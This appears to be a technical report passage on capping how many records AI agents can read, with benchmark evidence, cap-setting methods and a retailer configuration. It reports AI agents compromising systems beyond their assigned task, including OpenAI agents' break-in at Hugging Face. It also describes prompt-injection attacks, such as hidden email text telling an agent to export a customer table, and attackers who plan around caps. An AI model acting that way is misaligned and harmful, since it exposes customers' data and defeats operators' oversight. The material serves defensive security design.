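A read cap that is too tight keeps an agent from finishing legitimate work. Most of the evidence on how much caps reduce accuracy comes from tests of budgets that developers set to save money, since every search has a price and adds text for the model to process. Those budgets limit tool calls, not records, and the tests involve no attacker. The results are still relevant to security caps, because an agent stopped after ten calls lacks the same information whatever the reason for the limit.

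### Accuracy at different budgets

The clearest drop comes from an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) gave the agent seven tools for exploring a network of linked notes and database tables, and allowed it between 10 and 50 tool calls per question. If it ran out of calls, it had to answer with what it had found so far. With ten calls, it ran out on 118 of 258 questions, and its accuracy was 63.6%. About 164 answers were correct but only 140 questions ended normally, so at least 24 of the forced answers must have been right. With 30 calls, the agent ran out on only 11 questions, and a larger budget brought no further gain. The same model scored 87.6% in the main test, where it had 45 turns.

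Simpler questions need far fewer calls. In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) tested six models with caps of one, two and three searches, and with no cap. Each search returned five passages. After the last permitted search, the software removed the search tool and the model had to answer. The table shows the six models' average accuracy on three sets of about 500 questions each.

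| Question set | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (single facts) | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (longer chains of facts) | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 34.4% |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that the gains flatten after about three searches, but the averages support this only for HotpotQA. On the other two sets, removing the cap added 4.5 and 5.9 points, and the stronger models got most of the benefit. Averaged across the three sets, a cap of three lowered the scores of o4-mini, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1-mini by 5.5 to 7.6 points. Two of the three smaller models lost about 1.6 points, and the third did slightly better with the cap. All six models are old, and current ones are much stronger, so a cap of three would probably lower their scores more.

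Some questions take dozens of searches. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) studied six agents on 830 questions that require persistent searching in a collection of about 100,000 documents. They counted each search, together with any pages the agent opened before the next one, as an episode. They then used the full runs to estimate how a cap on episodes would have affected accuracy. They assumed that a cap of 20 would not have changed a correct answer if the agent had found a document containing it by episode 20. The agents would have kept an estimated 86.3% to 92.4% of their accuracy with a cap of 20 episodes, and 97.0% to 99.8% with a cap of 40. These figures are upper limits. Liu and Zhu did not impose a cap, and they warn that actually cutting the runs short might reduce accuracy further.

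*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling the limit from 10 to 20 searches made almost no difference to two models' accuracy on 100 hard questions about Korea. Accuracy fell from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B and rose from 12% to 16% for K-EXAONE. With only 100 questions, chance could explain both changes. Switching search engines had a much larger effect on Gemma, lowering its accuracy from 29% to 17%.

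Other agents keep benefiting from more searches for much longer. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gave 12 systems up to 100 searches per question and then recalculated their scores for smaller budgets. The systems' accuracy ranking became reasonably stable only at about 50 searches, and models set to high reasoning effort still improved after that. Even 100 searches were too few for GPT-5-mini at high effort, which ran out in 32.0% of runs and answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% at medium effort.

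### Why the curves differ

Much of the difference depends on how the budget compares with the agent's normal use. The factory agent made about 13 calls per question when its budget was ample, so a limit of ten cut off almost half of its work, and a limit of 30 was more than twice what it usually needed. Liu and Zhu's agents averaged between 20 and 32 searches. In these two studies, a cap at or somewhat below normal use reduced accuracy by 8% to 27% in relative terms, while a cap at about twice normal use reduced it very little. The retailer's limit of 50 records per case is ten times what a case usually needs, so it should rarely interfere with the agent's work.

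The amount of data in each call also varies. A search returned one document in DeepStress and five results in Liu and Zhu's tests, while a query to the factory database could return 50 rows. An operator therefore has to convert calls into records before using any of these curves. In Liu and Zhu's setting, 20 searches expose up to 100 documents and 40 expose up to 200. The second 20 searches recover most of the remaining accuracy but double the number of documents a thief could read.

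More reading helps only if the agent is failing because it lacks information. For five of Liu and Zhu's six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of the errors occurred because the agent never found a document with the answer. In the other cases it found one and still got the answer wrong. Lee and colleagues saw many failures of the second kind. An agent might settle on a plausible song before checking that it came from the right television drama, and then look only for evidence that supported that choice. With a limit of ten searches, GPT-5.5 used an average of 7.09 on questions it got right and 9.21 on those it got wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove ten were enough, since some failed attempts might have succeeded with more.

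Finally, a cap appears to reduce capability less when the model can answer from memory. When every document in DeepStress was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, apparently from memory. No model has memorised the addresses of the retailer's customers, and an agent that can't open a customer's record can't answer a question about that customer's delivery. The curves for general-knowledge questions therefore probably understate how much a very tight cap on private data would reduce capability.

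### Telling the agent its budget

An agent must know about a limit to plan around it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested Budget Tracker, a simple addition that requires no extra training of the model. The agent first receives short guidelines on how to search when its remaining budget is large and when it is small. After each tool response, it sees how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain.

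The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The limit applies separately to searches and to page visits.

| Limit for each tool | Without Budget Tracker | With Budget Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.6% |

An agent with the tracker did as well with ten calls as an agent without it did with 100. Cutting the limit from 100 calls to ten still lowered accuracy, in relative terms, by about 18% without the tracker and about 12% with it. These percentages are rough, because the gaps are only about two points and scores varied by about one point between runs.

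At the lower limit, the informed agent ran slightly more searches per question than the uninformed one (8.48 versus 7.87) and opened nearly twice as many pages (1.09 versus 0.60). The uninformed agent also used a generous limit poorly. With 100 calls available for each tool, it stopped after about 14 searches on average because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, which plans and checks its work according to the remaining budget. It separates clues that can produce new candidates from clues that can only confirm one, and keeps a checklist of what it has tried. It checks each possible answer against the requirements in the question, then accepts the answer, looks further, or gives up on that lead if the remaining budget is too small. It spends any remaining calls on new attempts, and a model chooses the best answer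 at the end.

With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. About half of that gain came from using the calls left over after the first verified answer, since a version that stopped there scored 18.7%. Newer agents may gain less from methods like BATS, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model and Lee and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 has since scored 84.4% on the same benchmark.

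Budget Tracker helps security by letting an operator set a lower cap for the same accuracy. But BATS pushes normal reading up towards the cap, so a hijacked agent that reads its full allowance looks like any other. For customer records, it is better to tell the agent its limit and tell it to stop as soon as it has what it needs.

Telling the agent its balance seems to conflict with the earlier advice to leave the balance out of refusal messages, but the risk depends on the kind of cap. With a limit of 50 records per case, a hijacked agent can take at most 50 whether or not it knows the limit, although knowing may help it choose which ones. If the allowance is shared or refills, knowing the balance and refill time would help the agent avoid refusals for weeks, so the operator should keep both hidden. The agents in the factory test and in McCleary and Ghawaly's study knew their budgets, so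 agents that run into a hidden limit may do worse than those curves suggest.

### Limits on a single view

An operator can also limit how much each request returns. When the factory agent opened a table, it saw the column names and three sample rows. Its searches by meaning returned ten results, and its database queries returned at most 50 rows. Dragic and colleagues compared it with an agent whose prompt contained the full description of the factory and its tables, about 17,000 tokens. With the best model, the agent that looked things up scored 88.4% while reading less than a third as much text as the agent given the full description, which scored 83.3%.

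Two of the weaker models scored higher with all the information in the prompt. GPT-5 Nano scored 76.0% that way and 70.5% when it had to look information up with tools, and 10.2% of its tool calls failed. Limiting how much a model sees at once therefore seems to lower scores only slightly if the model uses its tools reliably.

The test is weaker evidence about the 50-row limit, because Dragic and colleagues kept only questions whose correct result had at most ten rows, so the limit could hardly block a right answer. The database also did most of the reading. To count the late orders in each customer segment, for example, it may go through thousands of orders but return only a few rows. A meter that counts every customer behind the answer might block such a question, so the retailer could provide these totals as fixed reports and apply the strict count only to individual records.

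Coding agents also do better when they see a moderate amount at a time. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues varied how much of a file their agent, SWE-agent, saw at once. It fixed 18.0% of a set of software bugs when it saw 100 lines at a time, 14.3% with 30 lines, and 12.7% with whole files. Limiting each view can help an agent perform better, but it doesn't limit how much a hijacked agent collects in total, because SWE-agent could keep scrolling and the factory agent could send another query.

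### Tasks that need to read everything

A cap can prevent an agent from completing tasks that require reading a whole collection. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to check 20,000 refunds for fraud, but lets it read only 300. If 1% of the refunds are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but on average the agent will find only about three of the 200. If there is only one fraudulent refund, the chance of finding it is 1.5%. A random sample is good enough to estimate how common fraud is, but not to find every case. If the agent reads the first 300 refunds instead, the estimate is unreliable too.

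In legal discovery, a company has to find the documents relevant to a lawsuit and hand them over. An agent allowed to read only 10,000 of 100,000 emails can't do this by sampling. It could run a keyword search and read only the matches, but it would miss relevant emails that are worded differently, and those may matter most.

A cap can stop a large code change partway, which can leave the code worse than if the agent had never started. If an agent has to rename a function that 400 files use but can open only 50 of them, the program will probably stop working. The agent can often avoid reading the files, because ordinary programming tools can make the change everywhere without showing them to the model. Some audits can work the same way, with a fixed program comparing all 20,000 refunds with the matching orders and passing only the suspicious ones to the agent.

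The damage from a cap is harder to see in deep research, where an agent reads many sources and writes a report, because a report based on 20 sources can look as complete as one based on 200. The operator should require the agent to state in the report if it reached its limit. A higher cap isn't always better, since a larger budget made the shopping agent in the EcoGEO experiment more likely to recommend an invented product.

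An attacker could also exploit a cap to stop research from succeeding, by filling a topic with junk pages that use up the agent's allowance. When all the sources in DeepStress looked untrustworthy, GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out of searches in 62.7% of runs, almost twice as often as when the sources looked reliable. Capping the pages read from each site would help only if the junk came from a few sites.

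### Setting the level from usage logs

The rule of thumb of twice normal use works poorly when tasks vary widely. Suppose an insurer's agents complete 5,000 tasks a day. The median task reads 20 customer records, but one task in 100 reads more than 2,000. A cap at 2,000 interrupts 50 tasks a day and still lets a thief take up to 2,000 records per hijacked task, a hundred times what a typical task needs. Lowering the cap to 20 would limit the thief to 20 records per task but interrupt about half of all tasks.

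Setting a separate cap for each type of task narrows this gap. The table shows how the insurer's tasks might divide, with each cap at the 99th percentile for its type.

| Type of task | Tasks a day | Cap on records | Interrupted a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer questions | 4,500 | 60 | 45 |
| Claims with several parties | 400 | 400 | 4 |
| Fraud reviews | 100 | 20,000 | 1 |

The agents still face 50 interruptions a day, but a hijacked customer question now exposes at most 60 records instead of 2,000. Customer questions are also where strangers can most easily write to an agent. But a hijacked fraud review can expose 20,000 records, ten times as many as under the single cap. The insurer needs to protect those few tasks in other ways, for example by excluding emails from outsiders.

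The split also shows which tasks the single cap interrupted. If only fraud reviews read more than 2,000 records, all 50 daily interruptions fell on them. The cap was then stopping half of all fraud reviews, even though the overall interruption rate was only 1%.

Software outside the model has to set the task's type, for example based on the queue the task arrived in. If the agent could choose the type, a hijacked agent answering a customer's email could call its task a fraud review and get a higher limit.

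Usage logs can make the need for data look larger than it is. Liu and Zhu found that most search episodes added no new evidence, and that failed runs went on far longer than successful ones. The 1% of the insurer's tasks that read the most data may therefore include many that would have failed anyway. The insurer could calculate its percentiles from successful tasks only, which would probably give a lower cap with little loss of capability.

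Logs can also be too short. A week contains only 700 fraud reviews, and seven of them lie above the 99th percentile, so one unusual review can shift the estimate a lot. A log from a quiet summer won't show how many records the agents need after a storm. Logs also don't show how an agent would adapt to a cap. To find out, the insurer could apply the new cap to a random tenth of its tasks and compare the share the agents complete with the share they complete of the rest.

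Whether a lower cap is worthwhile depends on what interruptions and thefts cost. Lowering the cap on customer questions from 2,000 records to 60 adds 45 interruptions a day, which cost about $33,000 a year if each takes $2 of staff time. It also reduces the number of records an attacker can steal by hijacking one of these tasks by up to 1,940. If each stolen record does $10 of harm, the lower cap saves more than it costs when two such hijackings a year would otherwise reach the old cap.

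### When overrides become routine

People who run into a limit every day find ways around it, as hospitals have long seen. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that hospitals need the break-the-glass overrides described earlier because care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and because in an emergency a doctor's need for information comes before the patient's privacy.

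Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on such overrides and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Checking for misuse afterwards was also unworkable, because the log was huge and staff often gave a reason from a preset list or one that explained nothing.

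A cap loses most of its value if the people who can raise it approve requests without looking closely. Suppose an insurer limits its agent to 60 records per customer question but lets an employee raise the limit to 2,000. The employee sees 45 requests a day and approves 90% of them without looking closely. A hijacked agent that asks for more then gets an average of about 1,800 records, so the cap prevents only about 10% of the loss instead of 97%.

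Rostad and Edsberg found some informative reasons in the log and used them to work out how the hospital could meet the same needs without overrides. The insurer can do the same with its own requests. If many of them concern car accidents with a dozen injured passengers, it can make those a separate type of task with a cap of, say, 150 records. The employee then sees fewer requests and has more time to examine each one.

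## Read caps alongside permissions, monitoring and human review

Permissions and human review don't make a read cap redundant, but they address two of its limitations. A cap of 50 customers per case still lets a hijacked agent read the records of 50 customers unrelated to the case. Permissions can block access to most unrelated customers' records. When an agent requests more records than the cap allows, an employee can judge whether it has a good reason, which the cap can't do.

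### Permissions

According to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, agents can do damage because they have functions or permissions they don't need, or too much freedom to act without a check. The remedy is mostly to remove the unneeded functions and permissions and limit that freedom.

Companies often give everyone in the same job the same permissions. NIST warns that this increases risk when a role gives people more access than they need. The support agent's role covers a million customers, so a permission tied to a single case would be much narrower. When an email arrives, the retailer's ticket software, rather than the model, could unlock the sender's record, the records of people who received the sender's orders, and any accounts with the same phone number.

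A cap is needed mainly because those links don't always cover what a case needs. A parcel may have gone to a neighbour who is also a customer, or someone may have ordered under an old email address that isn't linked to the new one. The agent therefore needs a way to look up other customers, which again gives it access to the whole database, one record at a time. The cap limits how many of those records the agent can read. It also limits the damage if the permission software has a bug, such as treating every blank phone number as a match.

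A cap can't replace permissions. Suppose a man writes in to find out where his former wife now lives. He needs only one record, so even a cap of two would let the agent read it. A permission tied to his case would block this unless the database linked her account to his.

### Monitoring

OWASP lists rate limits next to logging and monitoring as measures that "will not prevent" the problem but can limit the damage. Slowing harmful actions gives staff more time to discover them, which is the same reasoning as in the loss formula.

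Agents need a read cap even when staff respond to alerts very quickly. In an August 2026 technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. An uncapped agent could copy the retailer's whole database in the hour these two steps can take, while the rate cap described earlier would limit it to 700 records.

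NIST notes that someone who has lost a permission may keep access to a file until they next open it. The retailer's gateway should therefore check at every query that the agent still has access, at the same time as it checks the balance.

Monitoring can catch harm that a cap permits. An agent that reads 49 customers' records in every case stays under the limit of 50 but reads almost ten times as much as usual. A monitor can also track what the agent does with the data, such as sending it to an unfamiliar address. However, someone has to decide to act on an alert, whereas a cap takes effect automatically. When a tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity by its agents on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

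### Human approval

The retailer could require an employee to approve every lookup of a customer whom the database doesn't link to the case. If two of the five records in a typical case needed approval, ten agents that each handle 200 cases a day would generate 4,000 requests. At 30 seconds per request, employees would need about 33 hours to review each day's requests.

Few people would still be reading approval requests carefully by the four-thousandth. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so approval can itself become a risk. If the retailer requires approval only when a case involves more than 50 customers, and one case in 1,000 is that large, an employee sees two requests a day.

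For very large requests, the retailer could require two people to agree. NIST calls this dual authorisation and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always approve together. This would take longer, and a case that reaches its limit late in the evening might wait until morning.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from private data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. They think a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each of the six designs they describe restricts what the agent can do. The designs follow the rule to varying degrees.

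| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can do nothing to the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and returns, for example, a yes or no | Make that model misjudge the file |
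| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Put a false value, such as a wrong address, into the result |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Change the text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the later answer |

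An action selector can make a cap unnecessary. If the retailer's chatbot can only fetch a link to the logged-in customer's last order or open the password settings, it can't read in bulk.

Map-reduce can justify lifting a cap for a task that has to read everything, such as the audit of 20,000 refunds. In this design, a separate model without tools reads each refund and returns only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", and ordinary software collects the verdicts. An instruction planted in one refund can then affect only the verdict on that refund, and no model that has read a refund can send anything out.

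The support agent fits these designs less well, because an outsider's email legitimately determines whose record the agent opens. Its plan might be to find the orders that the email mentions, open the matching customers' records and write a reply. The email can't add a step to this plan, but it supplies the order numbers. If it lists 500, the agent could open 500 records, but a distinct-entity cap would stop it at 50.

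*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further gaps. CaMeL, a code-then-execute system, doesn't protect the agent's judgement, and it assumes that the tools themselves are trustworthy. The paper does rate CaMeL as fully protecting the agent's instructions and the flow of data between its tools.

Text can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. An email might falsely claim that the sender manages a sports club's orders and that 300 other accounts belong to its members. An agent that believes this may open all 300 accounts unless a cap or a case-bound permission prevents it.

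Malicious tools are a practical concern too. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 add-ons for agents, and a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in a public collection. A malicious tool could request far more data than the agent asked for. A cap at the database would count those reads, as long as the tool has no other route to the data, but it wouldn't protect a password file on the computer where the tool runs.

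### When the model itself may be misaligned

The separation designs protect a trustworthy model from untrustworthy text. AI control is the study of how to use models safely even if they may be misaligned, so its methods can't depend on the model's good intentions. A read cap is useful here because it applies whatever the model intends. It also gives people time to review what the agent has done before the agent can read much more.

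*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. Actions that result from prompt injection don't count, because an attacker gave the instruction. Investigators may need days to tell whether an agent was hijacked or misaligned, and a read cap limits the loss in the meantime.

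The agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The retailer should therefore keep the meter and its settings on a system the agent can't change, and test them before relying on them. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did no harm but carried a foreseeable risk of a control incident. The retailer could investigate any unexplained refusal at the cap as a possible near-miss, even if the agent stopped at once.

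But a misaligned agent can do harm while reading very little, for example by changing records or sabotaging its work.

### Current guidance

Guidance for agents generally supports firm limits outside the model but rarely mentions limits on reading. OWASP's 2026 list ranks excessive agency third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

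NIST asked companies and researchers for their views on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all called for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Such a layer always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. A read cap qualifies, but so does an ordinary permission check, so the filings support caps only indirectly.

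NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of safeguards to particular kinds of system. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can add controls and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay would therefore be a natural place to recommend a read cap. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. (The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in US agencies.) The volume on agents is the last in the planned series, which NIST (2026) aims to finish in 2027 if it has the resources.

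NIST's January outline of its first overlay, on predictive AI, applies least privilege to AI agents and includes a control against exfiltration. It omits AC-23, which suggests limits on database queries, though NIST says the list of controls is incomplete. The overlays build on the Moderate baseline, which also omits AC-23, so query limits will stay optional unless NIST adds AC-23 to the overlay on agents.

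AC-23 suits agents well. Besides query limits, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-23* lists restricting the types of answers and applying differential privacy, which would suit the retailer's reporting agent.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege, a monitored gateway for network access and a way to stop agents quickly. None of their ten technical controls is a numerical limit on reading, but an operator could use the gateway to limit how much an agent reads from outside its own network.

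According to OpenAI's August 2026 plan, its approved network connections now have volumetric detection, which looks for unusual amounts of traffic, as well as intrusion and exfiltration detection. OpenAI is also tightening the isolation of its research networks, so volumetric detection is one layer among several. This is good evidence that a leading developer considers volume worth watching, but it isn't evidence for a cap, because detection doesn't stop traffic by itself and the plan gives no thresholds.

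### A full configuration for the retailer

The retailer now has ten support agents, which together handle 2,000 cases and read about 10,000 records a day. It could combine the safeguards as follows.

| Safeguard | Setting |
|---|---|
| Case-bound permission | The sender's record, plus recipients and accounts that the database already links to the sender |
| Search for other customers | One exact match at a time, by email address or order number |
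| Alert | At 25 distinct customers in a case, when the gateway also holds the case's outgoing messages |
| Cap per case | 50 distinct customers |
| Approval | Required above 50, with an absolute ceiling of 200 |
| Fleet-wide cap | 13,160 records a day |

An alert at half the cap works for a single case but not for the fleet, because half the fleet cap of 13,160 is well below a normal day's reading. A fleet alert at 12,000 would go off by chance about twice a year if the agents' daily totals vary independently, as assumed earlier.

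Suppose an attacker with a customer account sends an email at 10 o'clock. Hidden text tells the agent to export the customer table, but the gateway refuses because it doesn't allow that query. The email also contains 5,000 addresses from an old breach at another company, so the agent starts looking them up, one per second.

The alert goes off after 25 seconds. The agent will reach the cap 25 seconds later, too soon for any employee to react, so the alert alone wouldn't protect any records. Holding the outgoing messages does help. If the agent was going to send everything at the end, nothing has left the company, and if it sent each record as it went, the attacker has at most 25 records.

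When the agent has read 50 customers' records, the meter stops it and sends an employee a request for approval. The request shows that the database links almost none of the 50 customers to the sender, so the employee refuses and closes the case. If the employee had approved the request without reading it, the agent still could not have read more than 200 customers' records.

As calculated earlier, 100 such emails could expose 5,000 records if they all worked. If they arrived in the morning, the fleet-wide cap wouldn't prevent this, and the agents would run out of allowance before the end of the day, leaving honest customers waiting. But staff would see 100 alerts that morning. If one case in 200 normally reaches 25 customers, they would expect only ten alerts in a whole day. If 1,000 emails worked, the fleet-wide cap would limit the agents to reading 13,160 records instead of 50,000.

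A legitimate request can also involve many records. Suppose a company orders gifts for its 120 employees, all of whom have customer records, and the parcels go to their old addresses. When the office manager writes in, the agent can open all 120 records because the recipients are on the order. The alert goes off at the 25th record, and a reviewer sees that every customer so far belongs to the same order and releases the messages.

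The agent has to stop at 50. The employee checks that the order has 120 recipients and raises the limit for this case to 125. The extra allowance ends when the case closes, and the system logs who granted it and why. NIST's catalogue calls such an exception an audited override and restricts it to conditions and roles the organisation has defined in advance. The two checks might delay the case by 15 minutes during the day.

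The employee could have decided which request to approve by checking the order, which the ticket software had already looked up to set the permissions. The agents' totals alone were not enough, because both agents reached 50 customers quickly.

### A test of what the cap adds

The retailer could measure the cap's contribution by running the same tasks and attacks with and without it. It should use a copy of its systems with a million invented customers and no connection to the outside world. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems test controls before deployment, but using AI systems as attackers only where they couldn't harm critical systems.

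The test needs four versions of the agent:

| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other safeguards | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| With permissions, monitoring and approval | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 shows what a cap does by itself. Comparing versions 3 and 4 matters more to the retailer, because it shows whether the cap still prevents losses when the other safeguards are in place. If case-bound permissions already stop nearly all the attacks, the difference may be small.

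For each attack, the retailer should record how many customers' records the agent read, how many left the system, and how long it took to stop the attack. The loss formula assumes that the cap doesn't change the time to detection, and the recorded durations would show whether that's true. The averages should include failed attacks, and the retailer should report the largest losses separately because a few bulk thefts could account for most of the total.

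Planted instructions may hijack current models too rarely to produce enough thefts to compare, so some test runs should give the agent the attacker's goal directly, as Wu's pilot did. These runs show how much a hijacked agent can take, but not how often agents are hijacked. In some runs, the attacker should also know the cap and plan around it, because otherwise the test will overstate how well the cap works.

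The honest tasks must include large cases like the group order, in realistic proportions. The retailer should count how many tasks the agent completes correctly, how many need approval and how long customers wait. If the agent completes 90% of its tasks without the cap, the test would need about 1,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 87% with it. Using the same tasks in every version should reduce that number somewhat.

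OpenAI has made a similar comparison for other safeguards. In preliminary experiments, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its assigned task during security tests. With the system prompt and software from OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with a simpler research setup. Because the prompt and software changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The retailer can avoid this problem by changing only the cap between versions 3 and 4.
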